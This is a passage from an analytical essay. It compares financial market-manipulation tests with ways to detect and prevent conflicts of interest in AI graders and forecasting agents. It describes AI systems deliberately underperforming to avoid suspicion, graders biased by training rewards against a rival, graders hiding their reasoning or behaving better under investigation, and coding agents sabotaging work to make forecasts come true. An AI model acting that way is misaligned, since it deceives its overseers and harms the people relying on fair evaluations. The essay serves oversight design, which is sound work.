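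Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, told ABC News that the name checks had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. It is hard to tell how many they missed. A list of salaried staff won't include a candidate's brother, or a friend who places the bet for a share of the winnings. American exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should help investigators connect accounts with people, though it won't show who advised the trader.

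Public discussion mostly describes these cases as insider trading, but some also involve influence over the outcome. Prosecutors have charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for. A candidate betting on their own election may also have inside information, such as private polling results, but can change the result too, by losing on purpose or withdrawing.

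A candidate who bets on winning already wanted to win, so the bet hardly changes the incentive. A large bet on losing is much more dangerous. A company that runs a market on its own release date could therefore let developers bet only that the product will ship on time, much as Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares pay an expert only when a project succeeds. Developers who know a module is broken could still reveal something by declining to bet. But outsiders who bet against them would often lose to better-informed developers, and a developer with a large bet might ship an unfinished product.

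### What counts as proof

Rules on roles and positions reduce the number of manipulators, but an overseer still needs to recognise the rest. Prosecutors and regulators usually look for proof of intent, such as the messages and recorded calls in the Barclays and Optiver cases. Zhang points out that well-advised traders can avoid leaving such evidence by never mentioning in writing or on a recorded line that their trades move prices. The DRW case exposed a different problem with the artificial-price test, which requires someone to establish what the price should have been.

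Zhang instead proposes asking whether the trading would have made sense if the trader had held no contracts. This test doesn't require a confession or knowledge of the correct price. Wendy Perdue proposed a similar-looking test in 1987, defining manipulation as conduct that would be "uneconomical or irrational, absent an effect on market price". Zhang cites her proposal as part of a shift among legal scholars away from artificial prices and towards intent.

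Taken literally, each test wrongly flags some innocent traders. A pension fund that wants a million shares may spread its purchases over a week to avoid driving up the price. The delay would be pointless if its trades had no effect on the price, so the fund fails Perdue's test. It passes Zhang's because it would do the same without any contracts. A dealer who has promised to sell gold to a client at an auction price may buy exactly that much gold in the auction. The dealer would have no reason to buy without the promise, so the dealer fails Zhang's test despite gaining nothing from a higher price.

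| Conduct | Sensible without the position? | Sensible without power over the price? |
|---|---|---|
| A fund buys slowly to keep the price down | Yes | No |
| A dealer buys what a client ordered, at the price the client will pay | No | Yes |
| A dealer buys wheat to raise the price that her contracts pay | No | No |

Only the last kind of conduct depends on both the stake and the influence, so asking about both works better than asking about either alone. The experiment proposed earlier for timed tasks uses the same logic. It tests for behaviour that appears only when an agent has a stake in its forecast and can make it come true.

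End and colleagues describe dealers who start buying gold before the auction because a large order is risky to fill all at once. These purchases can push the price up just before the benchmark is set, which looks like manipulation to anyone who sees only the trades. End and colleagues recommend first examining the dealer's book of client orders. The orders would explain why the dealer bought gold, but they wouldn't rule out a financial interest in the price. A dealer that buys gold early at $4,000 an ounce and sells it to the client at an auction price of $4,010 earns $10 an ounce, so its early purchases give it the same kind of stake as Optiver's early trades did.

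### A grader that marks down a rival

Suppose a company asks a model made by developer A to grade answers from A's newest model and one from a rival, developer B. The company will give its business to the developer whose model wins. A has trained the grader partly on a reward that rises when A's models win. The grader gives the answers from B's model an average of 62 out of 100, and B complains.

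To prove intent, an investigator would search the grader's written reasoning for a plan to hurt B. Models sometimes leave such evidence, as the Claude Mythos model did when it submitted a worse answer because a perfect score would look suspicious. But a grader can mark B down without writing a reason, and if training only strengthened a habit of giving B low marks, it may have no plan to write down. The grader may also learn to leave out incriminating reasoning if the developer penalises it during training.

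A wrong grade is the equivalent of an artificial price. If the answers are computer programs, the company can run them and count how many work. If they are essays, it might ask human experts to mark them again. But if the experts' averages range from 60 to 72, the company can't show that the grader's 62 is wrong. Many of the disputed LIBOR submissions may also have been within a plausible range.

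Zhang's question is easier to answer for a model than for a trader, because the company can run the model again. It gives the grader 144 of B's answers without the stake, and the average rises to 68. If the change varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{144}} = 1 \text{ point}$$

A gap of 6 points is then very unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap on a single answer would prove almost nothing, so this method can show that the stake affected the grades, but not which ones it changed.

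It is hard to remove the stake without changing anything else. If the stake is a sentence in the grader's instructions, the company can delete it. The rival's name must stay the same in both runs, because Chae and colleagues found that labels alone change grades. But here the stake comes from training, so the company would need an earlier version of the grader, saved before A added the reward. That version might also be stricter or less skilled in general, so the company should have both versions grade answers from models that neither has any reason to favour.

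| | Answers from B | Answers from unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Version before the reward | 68 | 70 |
| Current version | 62 | 69 |

The current version grades everyone else one point lower and B six points lower. The five-point difference is the best estimate of how much the reward lowered B's grade, though it could include some other effect of the later training that happened to hurt B in particular. The company can look for such effects by training another copy with a reward that rises when B wins.

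| Test | Records it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The grader's reasoning and its messages to other systems | A grader may not write down its reason, or may not have one |
| Artificial result | The answers, the marking standard and independent grades | Honest graders can disagree by more than the distortion |
| Conduct without the stake | Saved versions of the grader, exact instructions and settings, and an account of what training rewarded | Removing the stake may change something else or reveal the test |

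The records in the last row matter most because nobody can reconstruct them later. If a company buys access to a grader over the internet, the supplier may later replace the version the company used. The company could require the supplier to keep old versions for a fixed period, as IOSCO does with submitters' records, and to let an auditor run them. The auditor should rerun the original inputs unchanged, since a grader may behave better if it detects an investigation.

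If the company only wants a fair comparison, it can stop here and find another grader. It doesn't need to prove that the grader lied, just as Britain's financial regulator didn't have to prove that each of Barclays' submissions was false.

### Roles for AI evaluators

The most obvious precaution in this example is to choose a grader that neither A nor B made. This removes the stake that came from A's training, but not the biases that many models share, since models trained on similar text may all prefer the same style of answer. In the hiring study by Xu and colleagues, the bias was probably mostly towards machine-written text in general, so a grader from a different company might have treated applicants with human-written summaries just as badly.

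Independence can also fail when A chooses the grader. Suppose A tries five outside graders, none with any bias or stake, whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points. If A publishes only the highest of the five scores, it will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A can avoid this by naming the grader before seeing any results, or by publishing every score.

Competitors can also check each other. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A rival has a reason to find faults that the developer has a reason to miss. If the two companies' tests of a model agree, neither company's interest easily explains the result. If they disagree, readers at least know which way each might be biased. This method depends on the companies continuing to act as rivals, since two developers that expected to test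 each other every year might both decide to be lenient.

#### What the grader should know

Benchmark administrators should disclose their conflicts of interest to the people who use the benchmark. Users of an AI evaluator likewise need to know what the score decides, who pays for the evaluation and whether the grader's training rewarded any particular result. Gupta and colleagues found that one sentence about consequences could change graders' verdicts on identical answers. Since the grader usually doesn't need this information, a company can publish what depends on a score but leave it out of the grader's instructions.

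Blind grading also hides who wrote the work. It takes little effort and would prevent the effect of false labels that Chae and colleagues measured. It works less well when the grader can recognise an author without a label. In the same study, a simple classifier could often identify a model from just the story elements that model had selected. A company could have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, but the rewriting might introduce errors or remove a real difference in quality.

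#### Checking a sample

A second party can regrade a random sample of the work. Suppose it checks one grade in ten and recognises any false grade it checks. A grader that falsifies one grade has a 90% chance of escaping detection. If it falsifies 50, that chance falls to 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. The company must choose the sample after the grading is finished, so that the grader can't grade honestly only on the items that will be checked.

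Such checks are good at finding large or frequent distortions but often miss a single false grade that decides something important, so the company should regrade every high-stakes decision. If the grader biases its marks but keeps them within the range that honest graders might give, checking them individually won't reveal the bias. The second party then has to compare averages, as in B's complaint.

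#### Keeping forecasters away from the work

The equivalent precaution for forecasts is to stop a system from acting on what it forecasts. In the release example, one agent would write the code and another would forecast the date. The forecasting agent would have no access to the code or the release schedule, and the coding agent would never see the forecast.

Using two copies of one model doesn't fully separate the roles if the developer trains both on a joint reward. The coding copy could then gain by making the forecasting copy's prediction come true, and might guess that prediction because it would have made the same one. Shared memory also defeats the separation if the forecasting agent writes its estimate in a project file that the coding agent reads. IOSCO asks administrators to control information passing between staff with conflicts of interest, and the managers would have to do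 the same for both agents' files and messages.

### When the insider knows best

All these separations lose information. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets* reports that the CFTC has asked the public how to weigh this loss. Informed traders may make prices more accurate forecasts, but they may also manipulate the market or misuse what they know.

Suppose one release in five has a hidden fault that only the coding agent knows about. The product has a 10% chance of shipping on time with the fault and a 75% chance without it. An outside forecaster can only give the average, 62%, for an expected Brier penalty of about 0.236. The coding agent can give 10% or 75%, depending on whether the release has the fault, for an expected penalty of 0.168. Using the outside forecaster therefore adds about 0.068 to the expected penalty.

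If the coding agent misstates its belief by *d*, its expected penalty rises by *d*², so its forecasts stay more accurate than the outsider's until it exaggerates by about 26 percentage points. If a company wanted only accurate forecasts and worried only about moderate misreporting, it would do better to keep asking the biased insider than to replace it with an honest outsider.

This calculation leaves out the coding agent's ability to influence outcomes through its actions. If the agent can gain by breaking a module, its forecasts may become extremely accurate while the releases get worse. The company then has a much stronger reason to take the forecasting away from the agent.

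IOSCO's compromise on traders suggests a way to use some of what the coding agent knows. The agent could supply facts that others can check, such as test results and a list of open bugs, and a separate forecaster could turn them into a probability. As in the benchmark principles, the forecaster would give most weight to what has already happened, such as a completed test, and least to the coding agent's opinion. The coding agent could still hide a bug that nobody else had found, but if an auditor later found that bug in its logs, this would be much better evidence of manipulation than a forecast that turned out to be too high.
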